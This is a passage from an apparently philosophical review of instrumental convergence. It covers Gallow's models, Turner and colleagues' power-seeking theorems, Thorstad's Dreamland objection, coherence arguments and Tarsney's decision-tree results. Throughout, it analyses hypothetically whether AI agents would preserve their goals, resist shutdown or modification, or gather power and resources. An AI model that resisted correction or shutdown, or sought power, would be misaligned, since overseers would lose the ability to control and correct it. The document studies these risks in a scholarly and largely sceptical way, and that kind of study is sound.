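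His example of the difference is called Pay for Ignorance. Sia wants only paperclips, and she chooses whichever act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. At the second of two stages, she can hand over one paperclip, and a predictor that is never wrong has already given her 100 if it predicted that she would. At the first stage, she can give up 90 paperclips to stop the predictor from telling her what it predicted.

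If she knows the prediction, she keeps the last paperclip, since handing it over can't change what she already has. If she doesn't know, she hands it over, because doing so is good evidence that she has the 100. A sophisticated Sia foresees this, gives up 90 to stay ignorant, and ends up with 9 paperclips. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, hands over the single paperclip as planned, and ends up with 99. An agent that can bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast, behaves like a resolute one.

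A resolute chooser treats a sequence of choices as a single choice among contingency plans, so Gallow applies Propositions 3, 4 and 5 to plans as he did to single acts.

### Take or Wait

In Gallow's Take or Wait, a new prize becomes available each day. Sia can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Each outcome consists only of her choices and her prize.

Suppose there are ten prizes, and Sia must take the last one if she gets that far. She has ten plans, one for each prize, and each plan's outcome is certain. If her desires are sampled normally, each plan is best for a tenth of the goals she might have. Nine of the ten plans involve waiting on the first day, so a resolute Sia waits 90 percent of the time. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the other nine and also waits 90 percent of the time.

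This is much the same as Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown, except that taking the first prize replaces being shut down as one of ten possible end states. Independent draws from a single distribution make all permutations equally likely, so the two methods give the same answer. Turner and colleagues count permutations instead of assuming a bell curve, so their result also covers goals drawn in other ways.

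Gallow accepts that Sia is biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. The bias exists in a grand world too, since outcomes in Take or Wait already record everything Sia did. But its size depends on the assumptions. If Sia felt much more strongly about the first prize, for or against, than about the others, she would take it almost half the time. The number of plans each choice leaves her also depends on the game ending when she takes a prize. If she could keep choosing afterwards, and the outcomes recorded those choices, taking the first prize might leave her with as many plans as waiting.

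Counting plans is also not enough when their results are uncertain. An opening move may lead to many plans that each leave a lot to chance, and by Proposition 4, each of those plans is less likely to be best. The two biases then work against each other, and neither is always stronger.

### Keeping one's desires

Gallow finds some support for Bostrom's claim that agents tend to preserve their final goals. In Gallow's example, Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or first adopt new desires that will certainly lead her to choose *a*.

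In a small-world version, she cares only about the prize. If she prefers *b*, she keeps her desires. If she prefers *a*, she gets it either way and is indifferent between keeping her desires and changing them, so no goal gives her a reason to change.

The grand-world version has four outcomes, one for each combination of prize and desires. Sia can't change her desires and get *b*, because her new desires would make her choose *a*. She therefore compares the one remaining outcome of changing her desires with the better of the two outcomes of keeping them. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so keeping her desires is best for two thirds of goals. If the distributions differ in spread, the proportion is still between one half and three quarters, by Propositions 3 and 5.

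If she instead has no idea what the new desires would be, and thinks they are equally likely to make her choose either prize, the value of changing is an average of two outcomes. With values drawn from the same bell curve, keeping her desires is best about 70 percent of the time.

This result is also about options, since Sia can choose whichever prize she now likes better only if she keeps her desires. But changing her desires can sometimes serve her present goal. Gallow imagines a pair of buttons that Sia will press repeatedly. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one as often as possible, and vice versa. If she now wants to press the left button as often as possible, changing her desires is the best way to satisfy her current ones. Gallow still expects the effect in the prize example to carry over to many other decisions.

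A bias towards keeping one's desires also differs from a bias towards survival. When a reader of his draft suggested that dying would mean losing a goal, Gallow replied that Sia's goal ranks whole histories of the world, including those in which she dies early or never exists. Her death would end her desires without replacing them, and the history that followed might still satisfy them.

### More choices without safety

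Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to separate survival from having more choices. Sia can choose a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again.

If the game has at most two rounds, Sia has three plans: take the safe option immediately, play once and then stop, or play twice. If the values of the five possible outcomes come independently from the same bell curve, a resolute Sia plays the first round for about 64 percent of her goals. Allowing more rounds raises the figure, because more of her plans begin with playing. Gallow thinks a sophisticated Sia would be more cautious than a resolute one, though still more likely to play than not. In the two-round version they would act alike, since surviving the first round gives Sia no reason to change her plan.

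Two features of the case produce this result. Under the assumption of equal means, Sia is as likely to prefer death to survival as the reverse, so the risk of dying doesn't discourage her on average. The safe option also ends the game, so it leaves her with no more choices than death does. In most real decisions, however, an agent that stays alive can keep making choices. Gallow's example proves that a bias towards more choices need not be a bias towards survival, but the two could still coincide in most decisions an AI system would face.

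### Gallow's conclusions about catastrophe

Gallow finds that Sia's choices are biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping more choices open, and preserving her desires. He considers whether any of these biases would make her likely to exterminate humanity.

A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them could be hard to predict because it could depend on how they responded. People might also threaten Sia's future choices by trying to destroy her. But other thinking agents force decisions on her, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. Her bias towards preserving her desires could make her resist being shut down for modification, though people might also help her satisfy those desires.

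He adds that an act can be very unlikely even when a bias favors it. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is very unlikely to say either.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false". He argues that, for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. Bostrom's thesis allows for such exceptions, since it claims convergence only across a wide range of situations. Without a probability distribution over decisions, Gallow can't say whether the exceptions are rare or common. His argument is more effective against the inference from random goals to catastrophe, which needs facts about the particular decision that the propositions do not supply.

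### The exchange over long plans

Gallow (2023) posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on an AI alignment research forum to invite comments. One reader objected that none of its models included anything like improving technology or gaining resources. The reader thought the sceptical conclusion came mainly from Proposition 3, which compares acts that can't put Sia in a better position for later.

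The reader suggested a more realistic model. The state of the world is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent acts for a million steps. It can make small changes to the numbers, or first take actions that give it more control over them later. The reader expected most random goals to favor gaining control early.

Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision, and that his results on sequences covered cases like this. He saw two competing biases, since more plans might begin with gaining power, but those plans might also be less predictable. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

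The reader then made the objection more precise by comparing two plans of a million actions each. One consists entirely of small edits, which change a number by 0.01. The other starts by improving technology, which allows edits of 0.1 from then on. Proposition 3 correctly implies that a random goal is equally likely to favor either plan. But instrumental convergence concerns the class of plans that begin with improving technology, and almost all of the best plans could belong to that class even if any two plans are evenly matched. The reader proposed testing whether a particular first action has a probability greater than 1/*n* of being chosen, in an example with no chance events and the same number of actions available throughout, so that neither of Gallow's biases would apply.

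The objection is right about what Proposition 3 can show. Take or Wait shows this too, since any two of its plans are evenly matched even though nine out of ten begin by waiting. But the technology example doesn't follow from Gallow's assumptions. If every complete history has its own independent value, and each first action leads to equally many histories, then improving technology is best no more often than any other first action. The reader had suggested a different kind of random goal, which could give similar histories similar values. Larger edits would then help because they let the agent reach a more varied set of histories, and the best of a more varied set tends to be better. The disagreement about technology therefore depends on whether an agent's values for different outcomes are independent.

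### An argument that goals need no protection

Gallow supports Bostrom on goal preservation, at least in simple cases. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents the usual argument that an agent devoted purely to maximising a utility function will never choose an action if it is intelligent enough to foresee that the action would alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the original one.

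Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. Means-rationality is the sense that matters for instrumental convergence, and it is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality.

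In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, so she had not failed to eat it, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. They conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

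One objection, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday, when she allowed herself to lose the goal. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because while an agent still has a goal, it can't fail to achieve that goal by having abandoned it.

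In a forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic responded with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and knows that she must keep the goal to get one. On this view, an agent is irrational when it fails to take a necessary means to its goal, which can happen long before the goal fails.

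Other commenters thought the argument worked only for agents that ignore the future. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips today and ten tomorrow. If it changes its goal today, it will make ten cakes tomorrow instead of the paperclips. Whether it has a reason to keep its goal depends on how it scores the two days:

| How the agent scores its options | Keep the goal | Change to cakes |
|---|---|---|
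| Today's output only, by today's goal | 10 | 10 |
| Both days, by today's goal | 20 | 10 |
| Each day, by the goal it has that day | 20 | 20 |

An agent of the second kind has a clear reason to keep its goal, but an agent that scores each day by the goal it has that day would change its goal if the new one were easier to satisfy.

Southan replied that the argument did not depend on shortsightedness. An agent could consider the whole future and still treat the failure of a goal as irrelevant once it no longer had that goal. He also said the claim was narrower than some critics supposed. Preserving a goal is usually useful and can be rational. The paper denies only that abandoning a goal is instrumentally irrational, and it does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

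For the formal models, the critics have the better argument. Gallow's Sia ranks whole histories by her current desires, including histories in which those desires later change. If her present goal leads her to rank a history with a blue wall above one without it, and everything else is equal, giving up the goal has a lower expected utility, so she won't do it. Southan and colleagues can avoid this conclusion only by denying that having a goal means ranking the future in this way. One commenter similarly said that the dispute was really about what a goal is, and Southan agreed that this needed more work.

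Their argument is more relevant to a system whose goals don't work like a utility function over whole histories. Commenters thought AI systems might nevertheless care about their goals the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and would therefore resist losing them. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it relies on an assumption about what these systems will be like, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

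## Why "most goals" depends on how outcomes are described

A claim about most goals is a claim about most ways of assigning values to outcomes, so the modeler first has to decide what counts as an outcome. If we know an agent's goal, we can use a coarse list of outcomes to find the best act, as long as the average value within each listed outcome doesn't depend on the act. Claims about most goals are more fragile, because splitting one outcome into several can change the share of goals that favor an act even though nothing in the world has changed.

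### Splitting shutdown into four

Suppose an agent can shut down, do job *a* or do job *b*. The figures below come from a new, unpublished calculation. They use Gallow's assumption that the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve. If each act has one certain outcome, all three acts are equally likely to have the highest value, so shutting down is best for a third of goals.

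We can describe shutdown in more detail. After the agent is off, its owner might store the machine, sell it, scrap it or lend it to a school. Suppose these are equally likely and the agent can't influence which one happens. If the value of each is drawn independently, the expected utility of shutting down is the average of four random draws, which has 1/4 of the variance of a single draw. This fraction, 4 × (1/4)², is the square of shutdown's magnitude, which is Gallow's measure of how little an act leaves to chance.

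Shutting down is best when its expected utility, S, is higher than the expected utilities of both jobs. In other words, S − a and S − b must both be positive. These two differences are correlated because S appears in both. If the two jobs have equal variances, the correlation is

r = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(a)),

and the probability that both differences are positive is

P = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π.

With one outcome for each act, r is 1/2 and P is 1/3. Splitting shutdown into four equally likely outcomes lowers r to 0.2 and P to about 0.28, and further splitting takes P towards 1/4. If we split each job into four in the same way and leave shutdown whole, r rises to 0.8 and P to about 0.40, and further splitting takes P towards 1/2. If we split all three acts equally, shutdown is still the best act for a third of goals, so P changes only when some acts get more detail than others.

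If the agent can instead choose among the four shutdown outcomes, it can get any of six outcomes with certainty, and a shutdown outcome is best for two thirds of goals.

| Outcomes after splitting | Shutdown split, chance decides | Each job split, chance decides | Shutdown split, agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 30% | 37% | 50% |
| 4 | 28% | 40% | 67% |
| 100 | 25% | 48% | 98% |

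Each figure in the table is the share of goals for which some form of shutdown is best. So when chance decides, shutting down counts as convergent in Gallow's weak sense if we describe the jobs in more detail, but not if we describe shutdown in more detail.

The share of goals that favor an act depends heavily on whether chance or the agent decides among the finer outcomes, which is a fact about the agent's situation. It also depends on how many outcomes the modeler chooses to list and whether the modeler gives each its own value. If chance decides, these choices have a limited effect, because Gallow's propositions imply that the share for any of three acts stays between 1/4 and 1/2. If the agent decides, each new outcome adds another plan, so the modeler can bring the share as close to 100 percent as they like by listing more outcomes.

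### No spread of goals is even at every level of detail

In the example, no distribution of goals can treat all outcomes alike on both the short list and the long one. On the short list, equal treatment requires the value of being off to have the same variance as the value of each job, say 1. The average value of the four shutdown outcomes on the long list must then also have a variance of 1. If their values are independent, each must have a variance of 4, so the agent will typically feel twice as strongly about what happens to its casing as about either job. If each has a variance of 1, their average can have a variance of 1 only if they are perfectly correlated, which means that the agent doesn't care which of the four happens.

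This is a version of an old difficulty with the principle of indifference, which says to treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimeters. If all side lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimeter. If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimeters are equally likely, only one in eight are that small. If we know nothing else about the cubes, we have no reason to choose one calculation over the other.

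Gallow wants a distribution that doesn't favour some kinds of desire over others, and he partly succeeds. If the values on a detailed list of outcomes meet his three conditions, and chance decides among the finer outcomes, then their averages on a shorter list meet the conditions too. So his result that any two acts are each equally likely to beat the other holds at both levels of detail. But the averages may no longer vary equally, and the ranking of three or more acts depends on how much each act's value varies.

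Counting permutations, as Turner and colleagues do, leads to the same difficulty. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favors robbery. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, only a quarter of the ways to assign the four values put helping first. He argues that a longer list of crimes hardly makes it more likely that he would have turned out to be a criminal.

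Thorstad thinks the natural way to read a claim about permutations is as a claim about luck. If most permutations of an agent's goal would make it resist shutdown, then an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have turned out otherwise. He objects that the model does not represent how agents learn their values, so it can't show which permutations could easily have come about. His example relies on a human upbringing, which makes some values much more likely than others. A defender of the result could doubt that training does the same for a machine, but that argument would be about training, and counting permutations would add little to it.

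### Dreamland

Thorstad applies this objection to shutdown. He takes the eight-state world, in which an agent can switch off, enter a left room or enter a right room, and replaces the off state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. In each state it carries out some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

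If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that, at every discount rate, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering either room for most distributions of goals. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each of them. With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a patient agent would enter a three-state Dreamland for 49 percent of goals and a hundred-state Dreamland for 97 percent. It would enter the original off state for 24 percent.

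Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to fix, because designers can teach their agents about Dreamland and let them enter it. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would recognize that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this answer. But if an agent would treat Dreamland much as it treats a single off state, we can predict little about what it will do by counting states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown depended on shutdown being only one state among many.

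Few defenders would choose the first answer, because adding states to a model changes the number of possible goals without changing any agent's goal. An agent that wants only to be in the left room will still go there, even if the model adds states in which it counts sheep elsewhere.

The second answer is more promising than Thorstad suggests. A defender can say that shutdown should count as one outcome because hardly any plausible goal distinguishes between ways of being off, while many distinguish between things an agent could do while running. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what agents care about, so it needs support from outside the model. The defender also has to apply the same standard to what an agent does while running, which might mean treating a hundred ways of arranging captured asteroids as one outcome, just as a hundred ways of counting sheep are treated as one.

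### Goals over whole histories

A modeler can add outcomes by adding states, as in Dreamland, or by letting goals depend on everything that happens along the way. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, pointed out that "coherence arguments" like Omohundro's, which conclude that a capable agent will maximize expected utility, do not rule out any behavior. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other.

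Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to a history with exactly those twitches in that order. To do this, it doesn't need money or allies, and it needs to survive only until it finishes twitching.

Shah's argument shows that a suitable goal exists for any behavior, but not how many goals favor each kind of behavior. Turner said on AXRP that convergence disappears for goals over complete histories, at least in worlds without chance. His remark goes further than Shah's argument because it concerns the number of goals.

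A small example shows how much depends on what the history includes. A robot must choose between staying in a shop and permanently entering a dark cupboard. On each of the next two days, it presses a red or a blue button. In the shop, a lamp lights up in the color of the button, but in the cupboard the buttons aren't connected to anything. Suppose the goal assigns each distinguishable history a value drawn independently from the same distribution.

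| What the goal can depend on | Histories in the cupboard | Histories in the shop | Goals for which the shop is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every button press and everything the robot sees | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Everything the robot sees | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Only the last thing the robot sees | 1 | 2 | 67% |

Over ten days instead of two, the share in the middle row rises to 99.9 percent, because the robot can see 1,024 different sequences of lights in the shop but only darkness in the cupboard. The other two shares stay the same. The robot, its choices, the shop and the cupboard are identical in all three rows.

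The even split in the first row does not depend on the exact distribution of values. We can pair each history in the cupboard with the history in the shop that has the same button presses, and swap their values. This turns every goal that favors the cupboard into one that favors the shop, and vice versa. We can't do this in the second row, because all the histories in the cupboard have merged into one.

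A machine that somebody has destroyed does not press buttons, so it is artificial to count what it might have pressed. This is a good reason not to use the first row for such a machine. But a robot in a cupboard is still running and can still choose, even though its choices have no effect outside. If it cares which button it presses, it has as much to choose from in the cupboard as in the shop. Such a goal is not necessarily absurd, since a person may care about keeping a promise that nobody else will ever know about.

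Describing goals as preferences instead of numbers makes no difference. If preferences among gambles are coherent, meaning that they satisfy the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, they determine a utility function apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Relabeling the outcomes in the preferences therefore relabels them in the utility function too, and the counts are the same. If we know only that the robot has coherent preferences over what it sees, we have some reason to expect it to stay in the shop, but if its preferences are also over button presses, their coherence gives us no reason to expect either choice.

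### Do coherence arguments still predict anything?

Shah's critics mostly accept the logical point but dispute its importance. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* agrees that a coherent agent need not be goal-directed, but objects that people often apply Shah's argument to the broader question of whether advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed. It considers how coherence arguments could affect a real system. The agent might have an incentive to reform its own inconsistent preferences. Its designers might have an incentive to make it more coherent, and a selection process that rewards success might have the same effect. Coherent agents might also have some advantage over others.

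These pressures matter because they favor particular kinds of preference. A firm that pays for working robots will replace one that twitches, even if its preference for twitching is coherent. The firm selects for results it can observe and use, so its robots may end up with goals that depend mainly on such results. This would make the second or third row of the table more realistic than the first. It's a plausible explanation of where goals come from, but coherence plays little part in it.

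*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that every object in the universe maximises some utility function, namely the one that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behavior and 0 to any others. But it argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as an expected utility maximiser, its behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to you.

To write down the twitching robot's utility function, we have to know every twitch already, so the function predicts nothing new. But "it wants to win at chess" is a short description that lets us predict moves we have not yet seen. A utility function is useful for prediction when it is much simpler than the behavior it explains, and a function that gives a separate, unrelated value to every history is about as complicated as a function can be.

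This doesn't restore instrumental convergence by itself. "Press the red button every day" is a simple goal that also lets us predict what the robot will do next, but the robot can pursue it just as well in the cupboard.

### Goals that ignore most detail

This also suggests a more general reply to the three-act calculation. Realistic goals ignore most differences between outcomes, so giving every finely described outcome an independent value is unrealistic. For example, we wouldn't expect an agent to be equally likely to love or hate being stored regardless of how it feels about being scrapped. If an agent gives similar outcomes similar values, splitting one outcome into several should matter less.

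We can test this by letting the values of the finer outcomes be correlated. If shutdown has *n* equally likely outcomes, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then the variance of the expected utility of shutting down is

Var(S) = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

When ρ is 0, this is 1/*n*, as before. When ρ is 1, it is 1, and splitting has no effect. With four shutdown outcomes and a correlation of 0.9, shutting down is best for about 33 percent of goals, nearly the same as before the split.

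Correlation has a larger effect when the agent can choose among the outcomes. The next table gives approximate figures for two cases. In the first, the agent has two jobs and four kinds of shutdown to choose from, and only the shutdowns' values are correlated. In the second, it has ten jobs and one kind of shutdown, and only the jobs' values are correlated.

| Correlation | Some kind of shutdown is best (four shutdowns, two jobs) | Some job is best (one shutdown, ten jobs) |
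|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 64% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |

The middle column supports the natural answer to Dreamland. If the agent thinks the four shutdowns are much the same, offering all four makes shutdown only a little more attractive than offering one. The number of shutdowns still matters as long as the correlation is below 1. With a hundred shutdowns, the figure is about 57 percent at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 98 percent if the values are independent.

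The right-hand column is less favorable to convergence. The argument that most goals favor staying on relies on an agent having many things to do while it is running. If the agent thinks most of those things are much the same, they don't add up to ten separate reasons to stay on. A realistic correlation therefore weakens both the case for expecting agents to enter Dreamland and the case for expecting them to avoid shutdown.

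In other cases, dropping independence strengthens convergence. Suppose an agent's goal assigns one weight to every bolt and another to every screw it has at the end, and adds them up. The agent can gather a hundred bolts, a hundred screws or nothing. If the two weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, gathering is best unless both are negative, which makes it best for three quarters of goals. If the three outcomes instead had independent values from a single distribution, gathering would be best for only two thirds.

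With ten goods to choose from, the agent gathers something for 1,023 goals in 1,024, compared with ten in eleven if the outcomes had independent values. Gathering nothing always has a value of zero, while each additional good gives the agent another chance of a positive weight. Designers usually reward having more of something, and if every weight is positive, the agent always gathers. The example leaves out the time gathering takes and any harm it causes, so it shares some limitations with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

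Goals that depend on only a few features of the outcome can also reverse a tendency. Suppose a robot can work in a storeroom or on a shop floor. In the storeroom it can only stack boxes, which can end in 50 different arrangements. On the shop floor it can clean or stock shelves, each with one final arrangement. If every arrangement has an independent value, the storeroom is best for 50 goals in 52. If the goal depends only on the kind of work, the shop floor is best for two goals in three. If the goal depends only on whether the robot is on or off, switching off is best for half of all goals, regardless of how many outcomes the robot could reach by staying on.

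The reply therefore succeeds as an objection to treating every fine detail as a separate, independent object of desire, as Gallow's assumptions require in a grand world. But it does not establish any particular alternative result. To determine the direction of a tendency, we need to know which features an agent's goal is likely to depend on, and whether an act gives the agent more of those features or only more variants of the same thing.

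### The description the agent plans with

Modelers may have less freedom to choose a description than these examples assume. A reader called ofer objected that POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of how well an agent in a given state could achieve goals in general, depends on arbitrary choices in how the model is designed. Turner responded in a blog post originally titled *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. He later shortened the title to *MDPs are not subjective*.

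In the post's strong form of the objection, a state the model shows as a single state "3" might really be a million different states that look alike to us. Going there would then give the agent millions of choices about where to end up, and most goals would favor it. A modeler could also redraw the world as a tree, with the same number of branches at every point and no path rejoining another. With independent rewards, every state would then have equal POWER.

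Turner writes that he used to find the objection convincing but now thinks it is wrong, because the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the model. In his example, *Pac-Man*, the model depends on what information the program receives, what moves it can make and what the rules are. If a million hidden variants of one position all gave the program exactly the same input, and the game continued in the same way from each, the program would have no means of choosing among them.

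This answers the objection for a system with a known design, and it gives a reason to reject some of the stranger descriptions. An agent that plans by predicting and comparing outcomes can act only on differences that its predictions include. If it represents every way of being switched off as the same blank future, shutdown is one outcome in its planning, even if someone else could distinguish four. Dreamland and the cupboard would count as many outcomes only for an agent that represented them in that detail.

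The answer still leaves the distribution of goals open. A fixed list of states determines what a goal can depend on, but not whether the values of those states are independent, which determined whether the figure was 67 or 43 percent in the example with four shutdowns. The answer also means that even if we can make a prediction without knowing a machine's goal, we need to know how the machine represents its possible futures, including which differences between them it leaves out.

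A programmer can look up the states of *Pac-Man* in the code. A system that has learned its own representation of the world doesn't come with a list of states, and as Thorstad notes, even current systems remain difficult to interpret. Such a system might also represent the future in more detail as it becomes more capable, and a tendency that held under its earlier description might not hold under the new one.

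## Ranking options by power in any finite decision tree

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has tried to prove instrumental convergence from weaker assumptions. He objects that earlier theorems on power-seeking assume a particular kind of goal, typically a discounted sum of rewards collected step by step. He also objects that they assume a lot about the environment, such as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's separate regions and rules for producing resources. The objection about discounted rewards applies to Turner and colleagues but not to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who restrict goals in a different way.

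Tarsney's own theorems cover any decision that a finite tree can represent, and any way of valuing the results.

### Trees, lotteries and random agents

In a decision tree, the agent chooses the branch at some points, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes, and Tarsney requires at least three outcomes. A goal assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1.

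A strategy tells the agent what to do at every choice it might face, and may include tossing a coin. Each strategy assigns a probability to every outcome, and Tarsney calls this assignment a lottery. The set of lotteries available on a branch represents everything the agent could still bring about from there. Tarsney compares these sets directly, whereas Turner and colleagues' POWER gives each state a number by averaging over goals.

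Since the agent can toss coins, it can also get any mixture of two available lotteries. If there are three outcomes, we can draw all possible lotteries as a triangle with one outcome at each corner. The lotteries available on a branch then form a region of the triangle with no holes or dents.

Like Gallow, Tarsney draws goals at random, but he requires the distribution to meet a different set of conditions:

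- It is *symmetric*: swapping values among the outcomes gives an equally likely goal.
- It is *regular*: it gives some probability to every region of possible goals that has a positive volume.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*: the agent has zero probability of valuing all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no real goal.

These conditions do not require the values of different outcomes to be independent, as Gallow's do, or to be spread evenly around an average. But symmetry rules out an agent being likely to feel much more strongly about one outcome than another, which Gallow allows.

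Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, is certain its goal won't change, and chooses at random between equally good options. He treats expected utility maximization as an account of what it means to pursue a goal rationally. He is skeptical of the argument that others could exploit agents that don't maximize expected utility, so training will eliminate such agents.

### Three strengths of convergence

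Suppose a ranking puts branch X above branch Y, and a random agent has to choose between them. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose X, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses X with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every pair of branches that the ranking compares and every distribution of goals that meets the three conditions.

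Tarsney then defines power in four ways. Each makes precise the idea that a more powerful agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

| Definition of power | X ranks above Y when | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery on Y lies strictly inside the region that X offers | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers a relabeled copy of Y's lotteries, and more | Weak |
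| Permuted interiority | A relabeled copy of Y's lotteries lies strictly inside the region that X offers | Strict |

A relabeled copy comes from swapping outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues swap states.

### More choices for a ship's captain

Suppose a captain can end her voyage in Lisbon, Cork or Bergen, and we don't know which she prefers. Signing a contract would limit her to Lisbon or Cork, while declining it would leave all three open. Declining therefore gives her more power by inclusion.

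If she values the three ports differently, Bergen is her favorite for a third of the goals she might have, and for those goals she declines. For the other two thirds, she can reach her favorite port either way, so she tosses a coin. Overall, she declines two thirds of the time.

The general proof has the same two parts. First, adding lotteries never makes the best available one worse. Second, because the smaller region is convex, for each lottery outside it there is some goal under which that lottery is better than every lottery inside. This stays true if the goal changes slightly, so such goals have positive probability.

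Half of the captain's chance of declining comes from coin tosses. If declining carried even a small penalty, she would sign whenever Lisbon or Cork was her favorite, so she would decline for at most a third of goals.

Interiority gives a stronger result. Suppose the contract now lets the ship's owner choose the port by drawing lots, with an equal chance for each port. If the captain declines, she can aim for any port, with a 60 percent chance of reaching it and a 20 percent chance of ending up in each of the others. If she values the ports at 1, 0.5 and 0, signing is worth 0.5 and declining is worth 0.7.

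She prefers to decline under every goal that distinguishes between the ports. If a lottery lies strictly inside a region, she can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the region, so the larger region always contains a better lottery. In this example, she would keep her choice even at any risk below one in six of going straight to her least favorite port.

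Tarsney uses this willingness to take risks to answer Gallow's objection that some definitions of power make it trivial that power is useful. He agrees that his first two results are elementary, but points out that we can also use them to determine when an agent would give something up for more power.

### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney also argues that these results cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. For example, an agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so only one lottery remains. If it survived, it could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival would give it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority.

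Tarsney says this involves "a modicum of idealization". An idle machine still takes up space and uses electricity, and its owners may treat it differently from one they have scrapped. If the agent cares about such differences, doing nothing is not a perfect substitute for being destroyed, and inclusion fails.

Information fits the framework better. An agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway, so free information never removes a lottery. A closely related theorem by I. J. Good shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Tarsney acknowledges that money, energy and computing power fit less well, because they would have to help with every possible end to satisfy interiority.

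His larger concern is that each real option almost always rules out something that another would have allowed, so inclusion and interiority will rarely apply exactly.

### Ignoring which outcomes the agent can reach

The permuted definitions are meant to cover more decisions. Tarsney reasons that if we don't know what an agent wants, a measure of its power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes it can bring about. So being able to choose between Cork and Bergen should count as much as being able to choose between Lisbon and Cork.

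Permuted inclusion is weakly convergent because symmetry makes a random agent equally likely to prefer Y or a relabeled copy of Y, and X is at least as good as the copy. But having more options in this sense doesn't always make X the more likely choice.

| Option | Lisbon | Cork | Bergen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Y, only option | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Branch X, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Branch X, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

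Swapping Lisbon and Cork turns Y's only option into X's first option, so X ranks higher. But the chance of Bergen never changes, so the captain chooses Y if she prefers Lisbon to Cork and X if she prefers the reverse, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra option on X helps only with goals that would have led her to choose X anyway.

Permuted interiority avoids this problem. Under some goals, Y is only slightly better than its relabeled copy. X extends past the copy in every direction, so it offers something better than Y for some of those goals, which is enough to make X more likely overall.

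Some agents still prefer the less powerful option. Suppose X guarantees at least a 60 percent chance of Lisbon and lets the captain distribute the remaining 40 percent as she likes, while Y gives an 80 percent chance of Bergen and a 10 percent chance of each of the other two destinations. X is more powerful by permuted interiority, but a captain who wants only to reach Bergen chooses Y. Tarsney proves this with an example that doesn't quite meet his definition, because its larger set of lotteries is a line and has no interior.

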